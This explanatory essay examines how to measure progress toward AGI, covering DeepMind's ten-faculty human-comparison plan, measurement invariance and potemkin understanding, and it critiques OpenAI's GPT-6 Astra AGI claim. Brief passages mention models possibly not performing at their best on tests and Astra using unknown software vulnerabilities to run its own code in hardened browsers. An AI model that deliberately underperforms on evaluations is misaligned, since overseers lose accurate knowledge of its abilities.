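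Mechanisms are difficult to ignore entirely, because the plan also calls for tasks that isolate one faculty. Finding one letter in a crowded display tests attention in people because they can't examine the whole display at once. A program that checks every position in turn could find the letter without focusing on anything. An evaluator therefore needs some idea of how the system found the letter to know whether the task still measures attention.

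### From tasks to a profile

In the first of the plan's three stages, evaluators give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and in how hard people find them, and they should be private so that developers can't train on them. An independent third party should audit the tasks and the results.

Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least completed upper secondary education (high school in the United States). Finally, evaluators calculate the percentage of the sample that the system beats on each faculty. They should include a margin of error, since a model's answers can vary widely when it repeats a task.

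Burnell and colleagues use three hypothetical systems to show how to interpret a profile. The first falls below the human median on at least one faculty, so it would probably struggle with some real work. The second is above the median on all ten faculties, which they take to mean that it can match at least half of the human sample. The third outperforms everyone in the sample on every faculty. They suggest the 99th percentile as a more practical standard, because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

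The statement about matching half the sample is true of each faculty separately, but not of all ten together. Suppose people's scores are normally distributed and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, near the top of the range that Ilić and Gignac give for human cognitive tests. The probability that someone is below the median on all n faculties is then

1 / (n + 1)

which is 1 in 11 for ten faculties. A system exactly at the median throughout would beat half the sample on any one faculty, but would beat only about 9% of people on all ten. Similarly, only about 9% of people would be above the median on everything, and roughly one in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile on everything. An evaluator who required either profile for AGI would be setting a standard that most people don't meet.

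A profile avoids weighing memory against reasoning, but each faculty score still combines several tasks. Burnell and colleagues leave open whether to add up the task results or use a statistical model, so the earlier problems of weights and averaging rules also apply within each faculty.

Comparing AI systems with people on cognitive tests has other limits. Some human faculties may not matter for AI systems, and some systems have abilities that people lack, such as sensing distances with laser light. Theory gives good reasons to expect each faculty to matter in real work, but researchers still need data to show that it does. A developer would still have to test a system on the actual job before relying on it.

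### The contest and the first measurements

Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests. To help fill them, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a website that hosts data science contests, offered $200,000 for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced two prizes of $10,000 for each of these five abilities and four grand prizes of $25,000. Entrants could submit tests from 17 March to 16 April 2026.

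The results came out on 1 June, according to *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece from nocode.tech. It names one grand-prize winner, GAUGE, which tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also repeats online commenters' complaints that an AI wrote another winning entry, but gives no conclusive evidence either way. Even if the complaints are right, who wrote an entry matters less than whether its test measures the intended faculty.

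*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, one of the prize-winners, describes Turn Bench, an entry for executive functions. In one of its games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm it could no longer finish in time. Its output described this as "a critical mistake", but it kept building. Another set of games resembles a simple Pokémon battle, and all five human testers found it easy.

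Five testers are enough to show that a game is playable, but too few to show how a system ranks against people. Even among 1,000 people, only about ten would score above the 99th percentile. Anyone can also play the games online, so future models may have trained on them. zxsimon also acknowledges that decades of research link human cognitive tests to success at work, while there is little such evidence for language models.

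As of early December 2026, Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a ten-faculty profile of a real system. In November it launched another test with a Kaggle contest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026) describes it as a test of language models' reliability across 544 prompts rather than of the ten faculties.

Other studies have measured parts of what the plan calls for. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, profiled six AI systems on 18 capabilities but left profiling people for later work. *AwarenessBench* (2026) compared language models with three groups of people. The models scored higher than all three groups on 9 of 13 cognitive functions but were weaker in metacognition and self-awareness. The gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged 45.27 points for the models and 9.44 for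 the human groups. This contrast probably exaggerates how alike people are, because group scores hide differences among members.

### Measurement invariance

Saying that a system has a better memory than 80% of people requires more than a higher score. The test must also relate to memory in the same way in both, which is measurement invariance. For any level of ability, it requires that

P(score | ability, person) = P(score | ability, AI system)

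Here P is the probability of each possible score. In other words, once the ability is known, the expected score is the same whether a person or a machine took the test.

Suppose people's average scores on a memory test follow the rule 20 + 10 × ability. A system that has trained on similar tests might follow the rule 50 + 5 × ability. A score of 60 would correspond to an ability of 4 in a person but 2 in the system. Placing the system on the human distribution would therefore rank it with people whose ability is twice its own.

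Invariance can fail even between groups of people. Average scores on intelligence tests rose for much of the twentieth century (the Flynn effect). In 2004, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues examined five datasets from different generations and found that the tests were not invariant between them. The higher scores therefore couldn't simply be read as higher levels of the abilities the tests were meant to measure. If the meaning of a test score can change between generations, evaluators need evidence before assuming that it is the same for people and software.

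Psychologists check invariance by fitting the same statistical model to two groups and testing whether the links between abilities and scores match. When one group is people, it is unclear which AI systems should make up the other. A sample might contain 50 versions of one model or 50 unrelated systems, and a result for either may not apply to later designs. Evaluators can at least check whether people and systems with similar total scores tend to get the same questions wrong.

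### A short program that took IQ tests

In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe presented a program of about 960 lines of code that scored near the human average on several IQ tests. It identified common kinds of question, such as number sequences, and applied a routine for each. It could do nothing outside those kinds of question, so its scores did not show that it had average human intelligence.

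The same number sequences can still be good evidence about a person. People who continue sequences well tend to do well on other reasoning tasks, so a tester can infer a broad ability from a few questions. The tester also assumes abilities that the test doesn't measure. Prunty and colleagues point out that adults in a hiring pool usually share basic abilities to perceive, reason and communicate, so employers look for what sets candidates apart. A tester can't assume that a machine has those basic abilities. Repeating ten digits is a sign of good short-term memory in a person, but a tape recorder can repeat ten thousand without being able to reason or communicate.

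In a 2012 article, *IQ Tests Are Not for Machines, Yet*, Dowe and José Hernández-Orallo used the program to respond to a proposal to give IQ tests to AI systems. They argued that these tests rely on assumptions about human test-takers, so a machine's score doesn't mean what a person's does. They favoured tests that can apply to any kind of system and that measure difficulty independently of what people find hard.

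A modern language model can write code, explain a contract and continue a number sequence, though no programmer wrote a separate routine for each. This makes it very different from Sanghi and Dowe's 960-line program. The private and varied tasks in Burnell and colleagues' plan would also expose many narrow tricks. These points answer much of the objection based on Sanghi and Dowe's program, but a system with broad abilities can still make errors that a test written for people isn't designed to catch.

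### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) turns this concern into a formal argument. A person who thinks that the three lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get the definition wrong and write faulty haiku in a predictable way. Because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, a few well-chosen questions can rule out all the usual mistakes. The paper calls the smallest such set of questions a keystone.

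A language model might misunderstand a concept in a way that no person does, and so correctly answer questions that would show understanding in a person. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding. In their example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and afterwards recognised that it didn't.

Some researchers conclude that tests designed for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts as people do. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a test could still be valid for a model that made very strange mistakes if the questions exposed them. The argument therefore supports writing questions aimed at machines' mistakes as well as people's, rather than giving up on tests of understanding.

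Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to judge whether examples fitted each concept, produce an example under given constraints, and edit one so that it did or didn't fit. The potemkin rate is the share of these answers that were wrong when the model had defined the concept correctly. For judging examples, the researchers doubled this share so that random guessing would give a rate of 1.

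| Task | Potemkin rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judging examples | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

Giving a correct definition may be too easy a test of whether a model understands a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore reanalysed the better models, also requiring several correct judgments before crediting a model with the concept. Under this stricter requirement, the models' results on new examples were only modestly better.

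Mancoridis and colleagues also devised an automatic procedure. When a model answered a question from MMLU correctly, the model then wrote related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. It also graded answers that it had deliberately made slightly wrong. The potemkin rate, again doubled, was 0.62, so the grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time. They call this rate a lower bound because the procedure misses cases where a model answers wrongly and then approves the answer. But some mismatches may be slips, which people also make about concepts they understand.

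The experiment's main gap is that no comparable group of people did the tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they think no person with the right definition would make, and some are convincing. But a student can recite the definition of a Shakespearean sonnet and still write a bad one. Without a human error rate, we can't tell from the models' 40% error rate how far they differ from people. The models are also from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates may be much higher than those of late-2026 models, though the argument about test design doesn't depend on these rates.

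### Similar scores, different errors

Later experiments compared models' errors with people's. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download, text versions of 13 psychology experiments and compared their results with the human results from the original studies. One experiment was the n-back task, in which the participant sees a series of items and must respond when the current item matches the one a set number of places earlier, such as two. Some items are lures, which match an item at the wrong distance.

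Models, like people, were more likely to respond wrongly to lures than to control items. But the models also responded far more often than people to ordinary items they should have ignored, so an evaluator who checked only the lure effect might wrongly conclude that models and people do the task alike. Most models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than people's did, and larger models were not consistently closer to people.

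Hou and colleagues also found that grouping the tasks by the cognitive ability they were meant to measure predicted models' scores no better than grouping them at random. This is a reason for caution about any profile of a model's cognitive abilities, because a memory score should predict results on other memory tasks better than a score from an arbitrary mixture of tasks would. But only a few groupings can be tested with 13 tasks, and the result may not hold for the strongest closed models.

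*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* also found that people and models failed at different parts of the same tasks. Only the top two models showed signs of a human-like pattern. The study's human baseline was 11 people, too few to show how much people vary. The two studies give good reason to doubt measurement invariance for these tests, but they can't rule it out for every test or future system.

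### Which people, and under what conditions

Percentiles also depend on the comparison group. Suppose a system scores 115 on a reasoning test, and three groups of people have these invented results:

| Comparison group | Average | Standard deviation | System's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 100 | 15 | 84th |
| Adults who finished secondary school | 108 | 13 | 70th |
| Professional analysts | 125 | 8 | 11th |

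All three comparisons are accurate, but they suit different purposes. A firm replacing analysts needs the last one, while testing a claim about ordinary human intelligence requires one of the others. Burnell and colleagues chose adults with secondary education because real work uses knowledge that people usually gain in school and adulthood. This is reasonable for judging usefulness at work, but it leaves out many adults who plainly have general intelligence. It also means that every percentile partly reflects schooling.

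Giving people and AI systems the same conditions, such as a time limit, doesn't always make a test equally demanding for both. In one minute, a model might draft and check dozens of answers while a person is still reading the question. Removing the limit helps people but also lets the model make many more attempts. Reporting results at several time limits would show how much the ranking depends on the limit chosen.

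Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the web during a memory test, giving people the same search engine makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory. Even without tools, a model may receive text directly while people have to read it from a screen. Burnell and colleagues therefore ask that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on the page.

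Motivation can affect the scores of both people and AI systems. Paid volunteers may hurry through a dull attention test, which lowers the human baseline and makes the AI system look better. zxsimon worries that models may not always perform at their best either. zxsimon describes a score as the product of capability and how well the prompt brings it out, and would like evaluators to test a range of prompts and report the range of results.

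### What a percentile means for a machine

A person's percentile on a cognitive test supports inferences about abilities the test did not measure. Someone at the 90th percentile for reasoning is probably above average in vocabulary too, because those abilities correlate in people. An AI system is not part of the population in which psychologists found those correlations, so its percentile only shows what share of people it outscored on that test.

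Percentiles also don't show how large a difference is. On a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, going from the 50th to the 60th percentile takes about 4 points, while going from the 89th to the 99th takes about 16. All scores above the best person's in the sample get the same percentile, so a system that recalls a thousand digits and one that recalls a million would get the same result.

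Prunty and colleagues avoid some of these problems by measuring how demanding each question is. A language model follows written rules to rate how much of each capability a question requires, from 0 to 5. The evaluator then estimates the level at which a system begins to fail. Prunty and colleagues compare this to high jumping, where knowing that a jumper can clear two metres predicts the next jump better than knowing that the jumper cleared 85% of past attempts. The scale still depends on estimates of human ability, because they chose the levels partly by guessing how many people could meet each demand, from most adults at level 1 to a small minority at level 5.

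Comparison with human results is still the best way to interpret many scores. A score of 70% on a new memory test means little by itself. If ordinary adults average 95%, the system has an obvious weakness, and if they average 40%, the test is hard. Researchers can report that a system beat 80% of the sample on these tasks without evidence of measurement invariance, but they need that evidence to claim that it has a better memory than 80% of people.

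If a definition of AGI requires a system to match people on all kinds of tasks, a clear failure is usually easier to interpret than a success. A system that repeatedly fails varied tasks that most adults find easy doesn't match people, no matter what explains its successes on other tasks. But the evaluator still has to work out which faculty failed. In the neuropsychological evaluation, leading models did well on text versions of the tasks but struggled with images, a pattern that led Khoja and Hiscott to suspect weak perception.

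## The September 2026 claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era," as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." By then OpenAI had published dozens of scores for Astra, including a near-perfect score on a benchmark built to measure the gap between AI and people.

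### Two declarations

AGI Society pointed out that neither man named a test or a threshold. Brockman said, "I do leave it up to the reader to decide for themselves," as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), which gives OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. Even if Brockman had that definition in mind, someone would still have to decide which abilities count and how many people a system must outperform. He called AGI "almost this blurry thing" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He thought the model to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after.

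Huang did not define AGI. According to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AGI had been achieved, so his belief did not begin with Astra's results. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) describes Nvidia's financial interest. Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. As the article says, none of this makes the claim false. But it is a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on Huang's word.

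### Games without instructions

The most discussed evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional games and the third benchmark in a series that began with coloured-grid puzzles. Its creator, the ARC Prize Foundation, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the games work. The player takes one action at a time and sees what changes, but gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. In one game, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols. To do well, a system must explore, work out the rules, infer the goal and plan how to reach it.

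The score depends on both whether a system finishes and how many actions it takes. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to set a human baseline for each level, which is the median number of actions among those who completed it. A system that uses more actions than the baseline needed more experience of the game than a typical successful player.

That baseline is harder to beat than "median human" suggests, because it leaves out people who didn't finish. If 60% of players finished a level, the median finisher did better than 70% of everyone who tried it (the 40% who didn't finish, plus half of the 60% who did). In one set of runs, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

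ARC Prize also examined how Astra played, which is evidence about response processes. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. In a separate ARC Prize experiment that allowed it to write code, Astra built a program to navigate the maze game, added others for combat and moving patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. Guessing or recalling stored solutions would not easily explain this behaviour.

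### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses on games it doesn't publish. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests. It also summarises long conversations, a step OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize repeated the test at six settings for how much the model reasons before acting.

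| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column. The 96% comparison with people comes from the adapter at maximum effort. With the standard harness, the score depends heavily on the effort setting, and the model scored lower at low effort than at none. This may be because a model with no private reasoning writes more of its working in the notes, which the standard harness keeps.

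OpenAI had argued for the adapter's settings before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, explained that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and runs them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. Keeping the reasoning and adding compaction raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

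The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that Astra's score should be taken as 62.7%. Many reports, including the outlet's own launch coverage, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Astra's figure came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. On the standard harness, the comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. The article also argues that the 99.9% belongs to "an assembled system", whereas OpenAI sells a model. This argument is weaker because, as the article acknowledges, any developer who buys access to the model can turn on the same features.

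ARC Prize now publishes both scores because they have different uses. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, since none gets special treatment, while the adapter is better for predicting what a customer would see.

The adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people. The human players didn't forget their plans after each move, and a test that made them do so would be a poor measure of their ability to learn a game. ARC Prize replies that the standard harness supplies all the information needed, and that a future AGI should be able to cope by keeping good notes. That may be a reasonable requirement for AGI, but it is harder than what the human players faced.

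The choice of harness may matter less to the human comparison than the 37-point gap suggests. OpenAI estimated from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. People as a group can solve every game, but an individual loses credit for giving up or taking many more actions than the baseline. Astra's 62.7% is above 48%, but the comparison is rough because Astra's score is for the unpublished games, which seem harder, at least for models. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the unpublished ones.

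Even a perfect score wouldn't settle whether Astra is AGI. ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that a top score would not prove AGI, and after testing Astra it said again that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Every game has fixed rules and a definite goal, which real work often lacks. Earlier models' failures on such simple games were therefore easier to interpret than Astra's success.

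### Figures that changed after launch

OpenAI also revised some of the scores in its announcement. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page and found that five metrics had changed within hours. Some changed again later. The last column of the table below gives the figures now in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model and test | First version | Later on 3 September | Current version |
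|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, internal hallucination test | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, internal hallucination test | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent software vulnerabilities | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

Some of the changes made Astra look better and others helped its competitors. Two Anthropic models, for example, gained between one and two points on a health benchmark. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run. It said it had made the changes to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by late changes, but wanted companies to state what had changed whenever they revise a score.

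Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under different conditions to get the highest score. OpenAI discloses that its figures are the maximum at any effort setting, but choosing a maximum still adds a small bias. If the scores of six equally good runs had a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would on average be about 2.5 points above a typical one. This bias matters little when models are 50 points apart, but it could reverse a close ranking.

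Reuel and Hardy also objected that OpenAI's technical documentation omitted the number of items in the hallucination test. Readers need that number to judge whether the difference between 4.2% and 2% could be due to chance. The standard error of a 4.2% rate is about 2 percentage points with 100 items and less than half a point with 2,000.

### A composite of seven tests

OpenAI did not combine Astra's results into a general intelligence score, but anyone can. The table uses seven benchmarks from OpenAI's announcement, all of which also have a score for Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model released in July.

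| Benchmark | What it covers | Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6 | 73.2 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using ordinary computer software | 72.6 | 70.2 |
| AutomationBench | Professional tasks | 41.4 | 26.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding with text commands | 57.9 | 52.6 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Longer tasks on a computer | 59.3 | 55.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions, with tools | 57.2 | 63.6 |
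| **Average of six** | | **64.3** | **57.0** |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games | 62.7 or 99.9 | 30.2 |
| **Average of seven** | | **64.1 or 69.4** | **53.2** |

Adding ARC-AGI-3 leaves Astra's average almost unchanged with the standard harness and raises it by five points with the adapter. The choice of harness affects Astra's lead over Opus 5 even more. Astra leads by 11 points if both models get their standard scores, and by 16 if only Astra gets the adapter. The Next Web reports that a harness built by Nvidia let Opus 5 clear every level. If Opus 5 had scored 100 with that harness, its average would be 63.1, one point below Astra's with the standard harness.

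Astra's ranking also depends on which benchmarks are chosen. FrontierMath alone accounts for more than half of its lead on the first six. OpenAI's own announcement lists Astra at 61.2 on the Intelligence Index, a ready-made composite from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Opus 5 at 63.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7.

Astra seems hardly better on the index than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 60.9, but The Next Web describes large changes in the index's components. Hallucinations on a knowledge test fell from 92% to 51%. Results on long knowledge-work tasks rose by about 80 Elo points, while results on economically weighted tasks fell by about the same amount. (Elo is a rating based on head-to-head comparisons, and a model rated 80 points higher should win about 61% of them.) Reynolds warns about totals that hide such changes. In one dataset Reynolds cites, adding irrelevant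 text to questions typically changed a model's average score by less than one percentage point but changed its scores on individual questions by nearly seven points on average.

The seven-test average also can't naturally be read as a distance from AGI. Most adults would score close to zero on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, so a person with ordinary general intelligence might average well below 64. The tests also score different things, since OSWorld gives partial credit and ARC-AGI-3 rewards efficiency. Averaging lets Astra's mathematics scores offset its 41.4 on AutomationBench, though a customer who wants office work done may have no use for the mathematics.

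None of the seven benchmarks tests whether a system remembers a user from one session to the next, stays coherent in a long conversation, knows when it is likely to be wrong or understands why a remark would hurt someone. The blog Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI's launch results also left out GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. GDPval is closer to the goal in OpenAI's charter than the tests whose results the company published.

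### Older proposals for testing AGI

AGI Society compared what was known about Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. Some, such as Steve Wozniak's test of making coffee in an unfamiliar house, require a body. Others concern employment or creativity. To pass the Lovelace Test of creativity, a system must produce something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. AGI Society found evidence for Astra on several of the proposed dimensions, but nobody had directly tested it on others. It also stated that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

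The comparison includes ten tasks that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage chose for a bet at the end of 2024. They agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks range from learning a new video game within hours to making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as writing after the launch that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded on any of them. But a short news summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, reports that he credited Astra with one or two.

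Within days of the two declarations, OpenAI published a proof addressing the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. AGI Society also points out that the discovery is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but not evidence that Astra could have found the proof itself.

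Astra does have mathematical results of its own. For more than a decade, the best known result was that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced the limit to 240, and Astra helped reduce it to 186. An evaluator can count this result in Astra's favour, though "helped" does not show how much of the work the model did.

### The case for the claim

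The best argument that AGI has arrived came from Forrester, a market research firm, rather than from Brockman or Huang. Its report, *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, applies criteria that the firm wrote in August 2025, more than a year before Astra's release, so it couldn't have chosen them to fit Astra's results. Forrester also accuses critics of raising their standard for AGI. Marcus had helped write the definition behind the AGI Score, which compares a system with a well-educated adult, but he responded to Huang with the ten tasks from his bet. Forrester considers several of those tasks closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

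Astra's range gives the argument some force. It has helped improve a result in number theory, learned unfamiliar games with fewer actions than most successful players, and laid out a circuit board in design software. While taking a test of recent software vulnerabilities, it found and used two that nobody had known about. Narrow programs like those that passed IQ tests in 2003 could not do this. It would also be odd to deny that a system has general intelligence because it hasn't won a Nobel Prize, since almost no one has.

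But showing that one standard is too high doesn't show that Astra meets a lower one. If the standard is an ordinary educated adult, evaluators would need to compare Astra with such adults across a broad set of abilities, and ARC-AGI-3 covers only some of them. Writing criteria in advance prevents evaluators from adjusting them to the results, but the criteria could still describe general intelligence poorly. Forrester's "barely competent" AGI is also a more modest claim than AGI as OpenAI defines it, which would be generally smarter than people.

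Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports an objection that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. The objection is not very convincing for ARC-AGI-3, where the main change was to let the model keep its reasoning, a general feature that OpenAI uses in its products. It could apply to other tests, and outside evaluators would need to rerun those with ordinary prompts to find out.

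If Astra's results were enough for AGI, several later models would probably qualify too. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November, at 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 99.95% and 95.0% for Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.1% on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7%. The top scores are now too close for ARC-AGI-3 to separate the strongest systems. ARC Prize's earlier study, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, reported scores below 0.5% for two leading models. Astra was also behind other models on some tests from the start. OpenAI's announcement shows three Claude models six to eight points ahead of it on Humanity's Last Exam.

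### Joining separate findings

Suppose that every one of Astra's scores is accurate, and that each is good evidence for the ability it is meant to measure. It still might not follow that Astra is generally intelligent. Reynolds examined this kind of inference in July 2026, two months before the release, and summarised the problem in a formula:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Here C₁ and C₂ are two steps in an argument, and Warr means that the evidence for a step is good enough for its purpose. The formula means that good evidence for each step separately doesn't guarantee good evidence for the two together.

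The steps of an argument can fail to connect because they concern different things. In Reynolds's example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of invented citations in drafts from a product that searches for its own sources. These findings do not show that the reviewed drafts are reliable. If the product overlooks a crucial case in one draft out of five, and nobody checks for missing cases, a fifth of the final documents are seriously defective even though both findings are true.

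The join can also fail when the steps do concern the same thing. Imagine that a benchmark correctly predicts which of two systems writes fewer defective drafts, and that reviewers catch 90% of the defects overall. These invented figures are per 100 drafts from each system:

| | Higher-scoring system | Lower-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 10 | 30 |
| Defects that reviewers catch | 6 | 30 |
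| Defects expected to remain, at a 90% catch rate | 1 | 3 |
| Defects that actually remain | 4 | 0 |

The reviewers catch 36 of the 40 defects, so the 90% figure is correct. But the better system's rare mistakes are subtle while the other system's are obvious, so anyone who combines the two accurate findings will predict the wrong winner.

Some arguments about Astra similarly chain one inference to another. One might infer from its performance on ARC-AGI-3 that it learns new environments efficiently, and from this that it would quickly learn an unfamiliar job. The first inference is well supported for games with fixed rules, but the second concerns workplaces where goals conflict, colleagues change their minds and mistakes may not show up for months. To support it, researchers would have to test, preferably across many systems, whether efficient learning in the games predicts efficient learning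 in such workplaces.

Adding more domains doesn't by itself solve the problem. Reynolds uses a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green equally as well as the hypothesis that emeralds are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Past observations alone can't separate the two, because they differ only about emeralds that nobody has examined yet.

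Success in law, mathematics, coding and spatial puzzles is consistent with general intelligence, but also with narrower explanations. The system might do well only on tasks with familiar interfaces, only on material that overlaps with its training, or only on short tasks. An evaluator can distinguish these explanations only by testing cases where they imply different results.

Astra's results count against some of the narrower hypotheses. Its results on unpublished interactive games, for example, are hard to explain by memorised answers to fixed questions. The results are still consistent with the hypothesis that Astra is strongest on closed problems with a definite solution. Tech Trenches observes that OpenAI's headline results, in mathematics, puzzles and software exploits, all involve problems of this kind. Astra scored between 97% and 100% on them, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench and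 50% on OpenAI's internal design tasks. This pattern is suggestive at best, because the scores also depend on how difficult each test's creators made it.

Several independent tests can support the same conclusion without forming a chain, which Reynolds calls convergence, so the separate results may still have value together. But fewer of Astra's tests are independent than the length of OpenAI's table suggests, because OpenAI ran many of them itself and chose which to publish. ARC Prize's evaluation is valuable partly because an outside organisation carried it out.

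A company deciding whether to use Astra can avoid most of this dispute by testing the system on the company's own work. Reynolds describes how a law firm could sample its past requests, have the system draft answers under the usual review procedure, and count the defects that remain.

### What still depends on the label

For several years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft used AGI as a contractual trigger. According to an account from The New Stack that Siegler quotes, a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer had this contractual role and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Other contracts may still use the term. No regulator certifies AGI, according to The Next Web, so a court interpreting one of these contracts would have to rely on whatever definition the parties had written into it.

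Investors also seem to have attached little importance to Huang's declaration, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026).

A much narrower label than AGI had immediate effects. Astra was the first model OpenAI classified as "critical" for cybersecurity under its safety framework. According to Axios, a model at this level can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release for extra safety testing once it realised Astra might reach this level, and it restricted the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

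That threshold concerns one kind of ability, and a low score in another domain can't offset it. Evaluators can also test for it fairly directly. Experts who examined Astra without its usual safeguards found that it could use previously unknown vulnerabilities to run its own code in hardened web browsers. OpenAI could act on that finding without deciding whether Astra was AGI.
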